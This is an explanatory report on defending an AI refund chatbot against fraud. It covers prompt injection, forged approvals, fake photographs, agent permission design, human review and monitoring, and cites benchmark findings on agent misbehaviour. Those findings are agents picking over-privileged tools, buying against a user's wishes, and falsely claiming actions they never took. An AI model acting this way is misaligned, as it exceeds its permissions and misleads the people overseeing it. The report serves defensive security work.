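If the retailer's test does produce successes, the remaining uncertainty is less of a problem. Thirty wrongful refunds in 300 independent trials would suggest a rate between about 7% and 14%, or a loss of roughly $3,000 to $5,300 in the example with 100 fraudsters and five tries each. The number of people who might learn of a working method is far more uncertain, so after the first few hundred trials the retailer will probably gain more from studying how refund tricks spread than from measuring the rate more precisely. The rate applies only to the model and instructions tested, so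 the retailer needs to test again after changing either.

### Why severity scores fit poorly

Security teams often rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each one from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access and help they need, and how much a successful attack affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. This works reasonably well for a bug in widely used software, where everyone who runs it needs to know how urgently to install a fix.

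CVSS has no field for a success rate. In version 3.1, an analyst must rate the attack's complexity as low, meaning an attacker can expect repeatable success, or high, meaning success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. A false refund claim that works one time in ten doesn't fit either description well. If the analyst treats the claim as an internet attack that requires a customer login and has a small effect on integrity, it scores 4.3 (medium) with low complexity and 3.1 (low) with high complexity.

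The basic score also leaves out how many people will try and how much money each can take. The false claim scores 4.3 whether 41 fraudsters take $4,100 or 1,800 people take $180,000. CVSS lets analysts adjust the score for the availability of attack tools and the importance of the affected system, but the adjusted score is still not an estimate of loss.

STRIDE-AI multiplies likelihood by impact, but the result can still hide the effect of repeated tries. The retailer should keep CVSS for ordinary software bugs and rank threats to the refund decision by expected monthly loss in dollars, with one figure for fraudsters acting separately and another for a method that has spread.

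## Choosing controls that hold when the model is deceived

Even extensive testing can't rule out that someone will deceive the model, so the retailer should design its refund desk assuming someone will. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises designers to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that restricts what the system can do, and less on keeping malicious text away from the model. David C suggests that a language model may not suit the process if the business can't tolerate the remaining risk.

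To compare controls, an analyst can assume the model already believes the customer's story and ask what each control would still prevent. By that measure, removing a permission is the strongest control and telling the model to be careful is the weakest. The strongest controls don't necessarily save the most money. They would stop the $900 refund and the stolen account, but they do little about a false $60 claim. Stopping that depends mostly on limits and evidence.

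### Approved transactions and the confused deputy

The ideas behind most of these controls are older than language models. In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that security research had served the military's need for secrecy and neglected integrity, which matters more to businesses. Integrity here means preventing improper changes to records. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, on a meeting held that October, summarizes their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

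A well-formed transaction is an approved procedure that can change data only in valid ways. A bookkeeper, for example, posts matching entries to two accounts instead of overwriting a balance. In the Clark-Wilson model, people can change protected data only through such procedures, and a procedure that receives outside input must either turn it into valid data or reject it. The retailer should treat everything the language model writes as outside input. Its current refund function doesn't meet this requirement because it pays any amount to any card.

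Separation of duties means that no person or program can complete a transaction alone. For example, the model could request a refund, but the payment would also need a record that someone else made, such as the warehouse's scan of the returned item.

The other idea comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, but no way to specify which it was using.

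Hardy found that adding rules about file names didn't work well. The last written version of the rules for opening a file had fourteen "ands" and "ors". The better solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

The refund desk has the same problem when a thief names a card and the model uses the retailer's authority to send a refund to it. David C writes that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only reduce the risk. The retailer can still apply Hardy's solution to the software around the model by starting each chat with a reference to the logged-in customer's own orders and giving the model no way to name any other order. The model then can't refund a stranger's purchase, even if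 it is deceived.

### Removing the permission

The retailer's model can change the email address that receives password resets, although few refund conversations require this. Removing the permission would stop every attack that depends on it, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Customers who have lost access to their mailbox would have to use a separate, slower recovery process.

Telling the model to avoid the function isn't enough if the function is still available. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, ToolPrivBench, in which models often chose a more powerful tool when a less powerful one would have worked, and did so more often after a temporary failure. An agent might therefore use the general function for editing customer records because the function for delivery addresses had timed out.

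Removing a permission from the model fails if another function lets it do the same thing, or if a developer later restores the permission to deal with a backlog of complaints. It can also move the attack elsewhere. A thief who can't change the address in the chat will try the recovery process, so that process needs its own threat model.

### Narrowing the permission

The model needs some way to start a refund, but it doesn't need to fill in all five fields of the refund function. The retailer could divide them like this:

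| Field | Who or what should set it | What a deceived model could no longer do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order number | The customer, from a list of their own orders after logging in | Refund a stranger's order |
| Amount | The order system, from the price paid for the item | Pay $900 for an $80 mixer |
| Card | The payment records for that order | Send money to a thief's card |
| Waiver of the return | A fixed rule based on the item's type and price | Let a customer keep an expensive item |
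| Reason | The model, from a short list | Write a false story that later chats read as fact |

A function for correcting the delivery address in a customer record should not be able to change anything else. Tenable's travel agent could give away a trip because nobody had restricted its editing function this way.

Fixing the card field would also prevent mistakes that involve no deception. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) examined 252 tool calls that its software had blocked because of a wrong value in simulated customer service conversations. The software found a permitted correction for 88 of them, and 64 of those corrections sent the refund to the original payment method.

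Companies with many agents also have to prevent one team from widening permissions that another team has narrowed. Millstone (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, proposes that the data's owner set maximum permissions, which the rules for a particular agent can reduce but never exceed. Millstone's evaluation did not cover controls on changing live business records, so it is better evidence for protecting data than for protecting refunds.

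Narrow fields don't accommodate customers with unusual but genuine requests. Someone may have closed the card they paid with, or received the mixer as a gift and have no order of their own. These customers need another route, which attackers will also try to use. Narrow fields also don't stop a customer who chooses their own order, accepts the correct amount and lies about the damage.

### Checking identity and eligibility outside the model

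Before paying, the refund software can check that the customer is logged in, that the order is theirs, that the courier delivered it, that the deadline hasn't passed and that nobody has already refunded the item. These checks stop any false claim that the retailer's records contradict, however convincing it is.

The software that pays has to make the checks itself. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a shopper who tells an AI agent to find a shirt but not buy it. The agent buys one anyway, and the retailer accepts the order because the agent presents an access token the shopper may have approved weeks earlier. The token proves that the agent may use the account, but not that the shopper wanted this purchase. Similarly, a customer's login at the refund desk does not show whether a particular refund is due.

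Approvals should be specific. *APPA* (2026) ties each authorization to one exact call, so an agent can't reuse or redirect it. If a clerk approved a payment of $300 to the original card, the model could not use that approval to pay $900 or a different card.

Sankar and colleagues tested checks of this kind with five Qwen models. Their software compared every tool call with written rules, using facts from the company's database and ignoring claims in the text the model had read. In simulated retail, airline and telecom conversations, unprotected agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules prohibited, and protected agents carried out none. The agents completed 72.7% of their tasks without the checks and 70.9% when the software explained which rule a blocked call had broken, a difference that is not statistically significant. When the software refused calls without an explanation, the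 agents completed 68.9%, a small but significant drop.

The same researchers also ran deliberate attacks, and the success rate of direct prompt injection fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the protected agents in that test had no permission to change anything, which blocked legitimate changes as well as malicious ones, and the share of honest tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom part of the test, where honest tasks rarely required changes, the protection reduced task completion by almost nothing. How much the checks hinder honest customers therefore depends mainly on how well the rules distinguish permitted changes from forbidden ones.

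Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that such checks hold only if every action passes through them and the facts they use are accurate. Meta says the Instagram thefts happened because one route to a password reset did not properly verify the email address, which would violate the first condition. The retailer would violate the second if its software treated the account notes as proof of a supervisor's approval, because the model writes many of those notes from customers' claims.

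Palumbo and colleagues can also write rules about what influenced an action. One such rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email contains secrets and depends on untrusted text. The retailer can't apply a similar rule to refunds, because nearly every refund depends on untrusted text from the customer.

Checks on tool calls don't cover the chatbot's replies. In customer service and travel scenarios where the harm was in the reply itself, Sankar and colleagues found that attacks still succeeded 30.2% of the time, down from 41.0% without protection.

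### Limits per order, account and day

A refund limit reduces the loss when the retailer can't tell which claims are false. The refund software should enforce the $100 limit on automatic refunds and apply it to the whole order. If the limit applied to each claim separately, a customer with a $900 order of nine items could make nine $100 claims.

A limit per account stops people who repeat a successful lie. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), an article in China's *Workers' Daily*, describes a man who used AI to fake photographs of rotten durians and other expensive fruit. He obtained more than 100 refunds worth over 16,000 yuan and resold the undamaged fruit. A court in Hunan convicted him of fraud. The refunds averaged at most about 160 yuan, so a limit on the size of each refund might not have stopped him. A limit of three automatic refunds per quarter would have stopped him if he had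 used a single account.

Attackers know this and use several accounts. Merchants and platform workers reported that organized groups register these accounts with phone numbers bought on the gray market (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*). The retailer can also count refunds by payment card and delivery address, but then students in the same dormitory would share one refund allowance.

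A daily limit covers all customers together and so works against a method that has spread to many people. The retailer's model normally pays about $20,000 a day. Suppose the refund software stops automatic payments at $24,000 and sends any further claims to a queue. The table shows what would happen to $180,000 of fraudulent claims, if they arrive evenly mixed with normal ones and all the normal ones are honest:

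| | All the fraud in one day | The same fraud over 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal claims | $20,000 | $20,000 a day |
| Fraudulent claims | $180,000 | $6,000 a day |
| Paid automatically | $24,000 | $24,000 a day |
| Held back | $176,000 | $2,000 a day |
| Honest claims among those held back | $17,600 | About $1,540 a day |
| Fraud paid in total | $21,600 | About $166,000 |

The limit stops 88% of the fraud when a trick goes viral and the fraud arrives all at once, but only about 8% when patient fraudsters spread it out over time. In the slow case, more than three-quarters of the money it holds back belongs to honest customers.

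Lowering the limit would help less than it might seem. If claims arrive independently and individual amounts typically differ from the $60 average by about $25, the normal daily total has a standard deviation of about $1,200. A $24,000 limit would then almost never affect an ordinary day, but a $21,000 limit would affect about one in five. Real claims also bunch after holidays, so the limit should change with the season.

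The retailer also has to decide how to handle the queue of held claims. If the software paid them whenever the daily limit allowed, it could pay about $4,000 a day, and the entire $176,000 would be gone in 44 days. Somebody could also use up the limit early each morning to delay everyone else's refunds. Little public evidence exists on how well such limits work for agents, and Millstone excluded limits on totals and timing from the evaluation.

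### Delay and reversal

A delay gives the retailer time to cancel a payment after discovering a problem. Suppose every automatic refund waits three days and there is no daily limit. If the retailer discovers the slow fraud above, it can still cancel about $18,000 of false claims. But about $60,000 owed to honest customers would also be waiting at any time, and some of them need the money to buy a replacement.

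The retailer could limit this drawback by delaying only riskier refunds, such as those on new accounts, or by offering immediate store credit that it can cancel until the customer spends it. When someone changes an account's email address, the retailer could notify the old address and wait before allowing a password reset, so that an owner who still reads that mailbox has time to stop a thief.

Refunds for returned goods should depend on the item's arrival instead of a fixed number of days. Merchants told Zhang and colleagues that platforms often refund customers before the goods come back. After the refund, some customers ship the item and immediately ask the carrier to return it to them. Even a parcel that arrives may contain a counterfeit or a different item, so the warehouse has to open it.

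Delaying a refund provides no protection if nobody examines the claim in the meantime. It also creates a legal risk if the model has already told the customer that the money is on its way, so the model's reply should describe the refund as pending until the retailer can no longer cancel it.

### Separating the model that reads from the one that acts

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

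For a furniture retailer's chatbot, they suggest two of these designs. In the action-selector pattern, the model only translates a request into an action from a fixed list and never reads the results. In the context-minimization pattern, software deletes the customer's message before the model writes its answer. A customer who asks for a car quote and adds instructions to give a large discount would get an answer based only on the current offers.

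In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed, a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text, and a privileged model that never sees that text uses the tools. Ordinary software passes information between them, either in a restricted format or as a placeholder that the privileged model can use without reading its contents.

The retailer could use a simpler version in which one model reads the message and photograph and fills in a form with the item, the type of problem and whether the picture appears to show damage. Ordinary software would then apply the refund policy to the form. An attacker could not use hidden text in a receipt to request a new email address, and a story about a supervisor's approval would have no effect, because the form has no field for either.

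This also fits a rule David C takes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A customer may request a refund but not grant one, so a model that has read a customer's message should only be able to make requests.

Customers with problems the designers didn't anticipate would have a harder time. A mixer that works but smells of burning may not match any option on the form. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a fixed list of requests has the same disadvantage, because it blocks legitimate requests that nobody thought to include.

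The separation also does not prevent the reading model from filling in the form wrongly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for invoices and emails them to an accounting department. With separate models, a malicious file can no longer make the agent send other documents, but the agent can still mistake the file for an invoice. At the refund desk, a fake photograph can still lead the reading model to enter "yes" under damage.

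Dividing work between two models is not necessarily separation of duties in Clark and Wilson's sense, because the same false evidence may deceive both. In Project Vend, reporters used forged documents to get around the model that managed the shop. A warehouse worker who opens a returned box is a better second party because the worker sees the contents and doesn't have to rely on the customer's account.

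### Filters and instructions

Developers can filter the model's input for attacks and instruct the model to ignore them. Both controls are quick and easy to add, but an attacker who gets past them has the model's full permissions.

David C particularly warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. More advanced filters use another model to classify the input, but OpenAI says they usually miss fully developed attacks. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack to the company that resembled an ordinary work email and succeeded half the time in testing. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a filter that accepts only messages about furniture. Because the filter judges each message as a whole, an attacker can get a forbidden request through by combining it with a genuine question about a sofa.

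A false refund claim doesn't need a trick like this, because it is on topic and contains no instruction. But an honest customer who corrects an order number by writing "ignore my previous message" might be blocked. Instructions to the model can also hurt honest customers. When Yao and colleagues told Claude Haiku to treat customers' statements as unverified, it approved fewer valid requests.

These controls are still worth having against injected instructions. Anthropic's browser agent, for example, was far harder to attack with safeguards than without them. But the retailer should ignore filters when it calculates the most it could lose. It also can't judge a filter by the attacks in its log, because the log doesn't include the attacks the filter missed.

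### What can replace a photograph

None of these controls lets the refund software determine whether a plate arrived broken, and a photograph is no longer good evidence. The retailer has several alternatives, all imperfect.

Requiring the customer to return the item is the strongest control, since a customer with an intact plate can't send back a broken one. But postage may cost more than the plate, and sellers are unlikely to want rotten fruit sent back. This control also fails when customers damage the goods themselves, as some did by ripping clothing or breaking mirrors to support a claim, according to participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

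The retailer can reduce the cost by requesting returns at random. If it asks for the item in one of every ten low-value claims, someone who makes ten false claims has a 65% chance of being asked at least once. A customer who drops a claim when asked to return the item should not be able to make it again the next day. In the *Workers' Daily* article, a clothing seller agreed to a refund if the buyer cut up the garment, and the buyer sent a suspicious photograph of the pieces. The buyer dropped the claim when the seller listed what was wrong with the photograph, but applied again the following day, and the platform paid.

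Some merchants ask for a video from several angles, because image generators have had trouble keeping an object consistent from different viewpoints. This makes forgery harder for now, but one merchant told Zhang and colleagues that customers mostly refuse to provide live unboxing videos. The retailer also can't count on software to recognize a fake video. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven traditional detectors and reported an average AUC of 51.4%. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video, so 50% is no better than guessing. The average fell to 47.3% after the researchers simulated the effects of sharing the videos on social media.

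A unique code on the product can show which item is in the picture. This would help against customers who reuse pictures, such as one who claimed compensation from four shops with the same edited photograph. But a customer can photograph the real code on an intact plate and then add a crack with an image editor.

File metadata can show when someone took a picture and with what device. Beijing lawyer Wang Jialin told *Workers' Daily* that platforms often compress uploads, which can destroy this information. The retailer runs its own upload page and could keep the original file, but people can also edit metadata. Watermarks that image generators add have similar limits. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) says these systems depend on wide adoption, and cites research in which attackers who knew how a fingerprint worked could remove or forge it in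 over 80% of cases.

The retailer's own records can also help. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, recommends automatic review for small, ordinary claims and human review for large orders, new accounts and customers with frequent refunds. The reviewers would compare the claim with packing videos, original product pictures and shipping records. A packing video shows that the plate left the warehouse intact, but not what happened to it in the van. For very cheap items, it makes sense to ask for no evidence. A platform worker told Zhang and colleagues that the platform approves most claims of up to 20 yuan and accepts the loss.

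### How reliable image detectors are

Software that detects AI-generated images is not yet reliable enough to decide refunds. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant recent test, evaluated 24 detectors and general-purpose models on 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, recognizing 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the genuine photographs. The ten specialized visual detectors recognized an average of 28% and wrongly flagged 11.6%.

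Suppose 1,000 customers send the retailer photographs and 20 of the pictures are fake. At these rates, the results would be:

| | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Honest customers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12 | 8 | About 15 |
| Average visual detector | About 6 | About 14 | About 114 |

Even with the best model, more than half of the flagged customers would be honest. If the retailer refused all of them, it would turn away 15 people with broken plates to stop 12 false claims.

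The results could be worse for refunds, because most of the test images concerned news and other public subjects. Yu and colleagues found that general-purpose models sometimes used information about the event to judge an image. Kimi K3 identified a fake picture of the burning Hollywood sign partly from the fact that the sign had survived the fire. No model has comparable information about a customer's plate. Most detectors also missed small changes to genuine photographs, and adding a crack to a picture of a real plate is such a change.

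*TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on generated images that contain a lot of text, as a fake receipt would. After ordinary JPEG compression, the best detector recognized almost none of them. *Déjà VAE* (2026) found that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors work on images from the internet. It also warns that a false accusation can harm a real person.

The retailer can still use a detector to decide which customers to ask for more evidence. If it wrongly flags an honest customer's photograph, the customer would have to mail back a broken plate at the retailer's expense, which is annoying but much better than being accused of fraud.

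## Human review and monitoring after launch

Asking a customer for more evidence helps only if somebody examines it, and at the invented retailer that would usually be a clerk. A clerk can notice things the refund software can't, such as a photograph that shows a different mixer from the one ordered. But clerks' time costs money, customers can deceive them too, and a clerk who reads only the model's summary mostly repeats the model's judgment.

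### Which claims a clerk should see

The refund software should choose the claims for review, because a model that believes a false story has no reason to pass it on. The software can hold a claim when:

- the amount is above $100
- the retailer's own records contradict the customer
- the customer wants to use a new card or change the account's email address
- the customer asks for a person or disputes a refusal
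- the claim falls into a random sample.

The random sample shows what the other rules miss. Reviewing 300 of the model's 10,000 monthly decisions would take 20 hours at four minutes each. If six of the 300 turned out to be false, the true share across all 10,000 would probably lie between 0.7% and 4.3%. A reviewer won't spot a good fake photograph in four minutes, so the retailer should ask for some of the sampled items back.

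The 1,500 claims above $100 take 100 hours a month at four minutes each, which is less than one full-time job. Lowering the threshold adds work quickly. The table assumes an invented but plausible spread of claim sizes:

| Clerks review claims above | Claims a month | Hours a month | Value the model still decides alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 1,500 | 100 | $600,000 |
| $80 | 4,500 | 300 | $330,000 |
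| $60 | 7,000 | 467 | $155,000 |
| $40 | 9,000 | 600 | $55,000 |
| $0 | 11,500 | 767 | $0 |

Lowering the threshold to $80 would add 200 hours of review, or $5,000 at $25 an hour. The 3,000 additional claims are worth $270,000. If 2% of that is fraudulent and clerks catch half, they save $2,700, so the change loses money. It breaks even when about 3.7% is fraudulent. Fraudsters who learn of the new threshold will also start claiming $79. A lower threshold makes more sense as a temporary measure while a fraud method is spreading.

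### What the clerk needs

Suppose the model's summary of a $900 claim lists a visible crack and a supervisor's earlier approval. A clerk with the original records might find that the photograph shows another product, and that the "approval" is an account note the model wrote after the customer mentioned an approval. Research in 2026 found that customer support agents built on language models sometimes accepted forged approvals, so the clerk should look for approvals where supervisors record them. In one test scenario by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, a refund as new store credit is legitimate only if the account already has a matching approval on file. Clerks could follow the same rule.

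The clerk's screen should separate what the customer claims from what the retailer's systems recorded. It should also show the full photograph and any earlier refunds to the same account, card or address. Clerks need permission to refuse a claim, to ask for the item back, and to take ten minutes over a difficult case. Managers will be tempted to let clerks only skim summaries for a minute each, because the 1,500 claims would then take 25 hours instead of 100.

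Giving reviewers the original records doesn't guarantee a careful review. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. These participants missed events that the aid failed to announce. They also followed some of its wrong recommendations, even though other instruments, which were always accurate, contradicted it. Reviewing refunds is very different from a simulated flight task, but reviewers may also follow a model's wrong recommendation when the records in front of them contradict it.

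One remedy is to hide the model's recommendation until the clerk has recorded a first opinion. The retailer should also plant some known false claims among the real ones. If clerks approve 98% of what the model recommends, the model may be very good or the clerks may not be checking the claims. Planted claims can show which, and reviewing twenty a month would take 80 minutes.

### How often people fall for the same tricks

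The bleach maker Clorox sued its IT contractor Cognizant in July 2025 over a cyberattack two years earlier. According to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the complaint includes partial transcripts of three conversations in which a hacker asks for password resets and the help desk complies without verifying who is calling. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes the checks Clorox says it had prescribed. Staff were supposed to send callers to a self-service tool or, if it was unavailable, ask for the caller's user name and manager's name. After a reset, they were to email both the employee and the manager.

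Clorox says Cognizant repeatedly assured it that staff followed these steps. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services and that it had performed them reasonably. If Clorox is right, the hacker didn't need a clever story. Software that blocked password resets until someone had completed the checks would have made them harder to skip than a written procedure did.

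The attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) in April 2025 took more preparation. M&S chairman Archie Norman told members of Parliament that the attackers used "sophisticated impersonation", posing as a particular person with that person's details, according to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). A third party was also involved, and King's College London's *How M&S responds to its cyber attack could have a serious impact* reports that the attackers apparently got a contractor's support desk to reset an administrator's password. M&S estimated that the attack would cost it £300 million in profit before insurance and other recoveries. Co-op, another British retailer, saw malicious activity from an employee's account during an attack on April 25, according to testimony reproduced by Beyond the Vote.

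These cases show how much damage such a deception can do, but not how often help desks fall for one. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many false callers the staff turned away, which companies rarely publish.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested personal agents that could spend a user's money or reveal the user's passwords. A second model played a scammer who adapted to the agent's replies. In the Chinese version, the scammer succeeded in 16.9% of tasks against GPT-6 and 84.3% against the small model Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek-v4 checked the largest share of the claims it had an opportunity to verify, 31.6%, but still failed in 75% of tasks, so checking helps only if the agent acts on the result.

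It is unclear whether a model is easier to fool than the employee it replaces, because researchers design their scenarios to defeat models, while help desk failures usually become public only when the damage is large. A strong model that compares a refund claim with written criteria may well do better than a hurried clerk. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-6.1-Sol approved none of the requests that clearly should have been denied, whereas Clorox's complaint describes staff who didn't ask for any proof. A weak model under sustained pressure probably does worse than the clerk.

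The same average success rate can also lead to very different losses. Suppose one of the retailer's 20 clerks always accepts a certain story and the other 19 never do. A fraudster who tries five times and reaches a random clerk each time has a 23% chance of success. If 2,000 people each try once, about 100 get a refund, whereas a single model that accepts the story would refund all 2,000.

A varied workforce is a protection when thousands of people each try to get $60, but a weakness when one administrator's password gives access to everything. Norman pointed out that 50,000 people worked on M&S's systems and that an attacker had to be lucky with only one of them.

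### California's right to reach a person

From January 1, 2027, California will require large companies to let customers reach a person. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue and customers with a California account address. When a customer asks for a person during regular business hours, the company must make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day. It must also try to limit each later wait to 15 minutes and the total wait, including escalation queues, to an hour.

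Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation of the law and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under it. The law also excludes services with a free option, so it probably wouldn't have helped the Instagram users who told 404 Media they couldn't reach a human.

An earlier draft set the limit at five minutes. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the requirement too rigid. The final law addresses much of this objection by allowing appointments and accepting commercially reasonable practices as good faith.

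Suppose the law covers the retailer, and 5% of the 10,000 customers whose claims the model decides ask for a person. At eight minutes each, those 500 conversations add 67 hours of work a month. One clerk could handle the usual two or three requests an hour. But if 15 customers ask in one hour after Christmas, their two hours of work would fully occupy two clerks, and the retailer would need a third to keep the queue from growing. Staffing depends more on the busiest hours than on the monthly total. Clerks can leave reviews of large claims for the time between conversations, and they can book appointments for customers they can't speak to right away.

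The 15 minutes apply to reaching a person, not to deciding the refund. Clerks should know this, because a clerk who feels rushed is more likely to trust the summary. They should also use the same refund software as the model, with the same checks on the order and card. Otherwise a thief stopped by the software can avoid those checks by asking for a person.

Any transfer the model announces also has to happen. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a refund task in which a wrong reply claims that the agent passed the request to the finance department. In another task, the operator's instructions tell the agent to make the same claim, although nobody sent the request there. The retailer can avoid such false claims by letting the model announce a transfer only after the ticket system has created one.

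The chatbot's supplier may influence how readily a company transfers customers to a human. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building transfers into their products. Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, which removes one reason to keep a customer with the chatbot.

### What to log

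For each claim, the retailer should keep the full prompt, the versions of the model and its instructions, each tool call with its values, the results of the software's checks, the payment and the reply. When an item comes back, the retailer should add the warehouse's finding to the same record. These logs will contain customers' addresses and photographs of their homes, so the retailer should restrict access to them and delete them once the dispute period ends.

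The log should record actions using data from the software that performed them, because a model's own account can be false. In the Chinese tests by He and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed 195 times over 160 tasks to have done something it had not done. The researchers give the example of a model falsely claiming to have called the police. Adding safety instructions to GLM-5 cut the scammer's success rate from 61.8% to 36.9% but increased false claims of action from 187 to 221. Someone who read only the conversations would have overestimated the improvement.

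### Signs that a method is spreading

Suppose 2,000 people learn a trick that works 90% of the time, and each uses it once over a month. The retailer's model would receive about 400 claims a day instead of 333. Random variation would normally be about 18 claims a day, so the increase should be noticeable outside the holiday season.

The overall approval rate is much less useful, because the trick works less often than an honest request and so lowers the rate. If the model normally approves 95% of claims, the rate would fall to about 94%, and an analyst watching for a rise would miss the trick.

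Fraud is easier to spot in smaller groups of claims. Suppose new accounts normally make 20 claims a day and the model approves 12 of them. If all the fraudsters open new accounts, the group would make about 87 claims a day and get 72 approved, raising the approval rate from 60% to 83%. The analyst should also watch approvals that follow a denial in the same conversation, and claims just below the $100 limit. In the invented spread of claim sizes, claims between $80 and $100 would rise from 100 a day to about 167.

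People who copy a method often copy its wording, so repeated phrases are another warning sign. But honest customers also write "it arrived broken", and a fraudster can have a language model reword the story each time. The item, the delivery address and the sequence of requests are harder to vary, so the analyst should compare those as well. Spending a few hours a week reading forums where people trade refund tricks could also give the retailer an early warning.

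### What could have ended the Instagram thefts sooner

According to Meta's official dates, thefts through its recovery tool began on April 17, and the company discovered them 44 days later, on May 31. Meta didn't explain in its letter how it found the flaw. Publicity may have alerted the company. Krebs on Security reported that word of the method spread on several Telegram channels on May 31 and that hackers defaced prominent accounts that weekend.

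The clearest warning would have been a reset link sent to an address not associated with the account. The software should never have sent one, so a single case should have triggered an alarm. Comparing outgoing emails with account records daily could have exposed the fault after the first theft. This check would have to run separately from the reset software, or the same bug might keep it from detecting the mismatch.

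*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) describes internal Meta documents showing that intruders changed the user names of more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about 80 a day over the 44 days. The thefts may have been concentrated near the end, but an alarm triggered by a reset followed by a login from a new device and a name change would probably have gone off many times.

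According to the documents, about 34,000 accounts were affected, of which 20,000 were breached. Two-factor authentication may explain much of the difference. If so, thousands of logins failed at the second step soon after a reset through the tool, which would have been a strong warning sign.

The equivalent at the refund desk is a daily search for events that should never happen, such as a refund to a card that did not pay for the order or an automatic payment above $100. This search doesn't require an estimate of normal behavior, but it can't find false claims about broken plates, so the retailer still needs the less certain signals.

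### Who can switch off a permission

The employee on duty should be able to stop automatic refunds without asking a manager. M&S discovered its intruders on the Saturday of Easter weekend, and Meta discovered its flaw on a Sunday, so someone needs this power outside office hours. The off switch has to be in the refund software, not in the model's instructions. Turning automatic refunds back on should require two people, one of whom understands what went wrong.

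A complete shutdown would send all 10,000 of the model's monthly claims to clerks, adding about 22 hours of work a day. The retailer could manage this briefly by borrowing staff. M&S's general counsel, Nick Folland, advised other companies to make sure they can run their business on pen and paper. For a smaller problem, the retailer should be able to turn off the model only for photograph claims or new accounts, or turn off just one of its functions.

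When a company switches off a useful tool, honest customers lose it too. Meta told Isaac and Tan that its support agents had increased the number of users recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada by 30% in a year. After the thefts, it paused one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and left its other products on. That was reasonable if the fault was confined to the experiment. However, Meta may have decided this before finishing the review of similar recovery processes that it had promised regulators.

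Switching off a permission doesn't undo what the model has already done with it. Meta also canceled the reset links its tool had sent and required owners to pass a security check before anyone could use the affected accounts. The retailer should likewise be able to cancel pending refunds, coupon codes and changes of email address.

### When to redo the threat model

Most changes call for only part of the work again:

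| What changes | What to redo before launch |
| --- | --- |
| The model version or its instructions | The tests with false and honest claims |
| A function or field the model can use | A new column in the table of sources and actions, and tests of what the software refuses |
| A source of text in the prompt | A new row in the same table |
| A new route to existing software, such as a telephone assistant | Every test of a refusal, through the new route |
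| The refund policy, a limit or a law | The decision points, the software's rules and the list of statements the model may make |

A retailer that rents its model may not control when the supplier updates it, so the retailer should ask for a fixed version or run a small set of test claims every week. Fraud that wasn't predicted, at the retailer or another company, is also a reason to revise the threat model. Even if nothing important seems to have changed, someone should follow a recent case from the logs through the diagram once a year, because small changes accumulate and people forget some of them.

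## Research needed to adapt the methods

Companies still have to choose methods and controls without answers to some basic questions, such as whether a model approves more false claims than a clerk would. Five projects could supply many of the answers. This list ranks them by how much the results would probably change what a company does:

1. Measure how often people deceive the whole process, with human staff as the comparison. The result would help a company decide which claims to leave to the model.
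2. Keep an incident record that includes permissions, failed checks, losses and the total number of cases. It would show which controls to pay for first.
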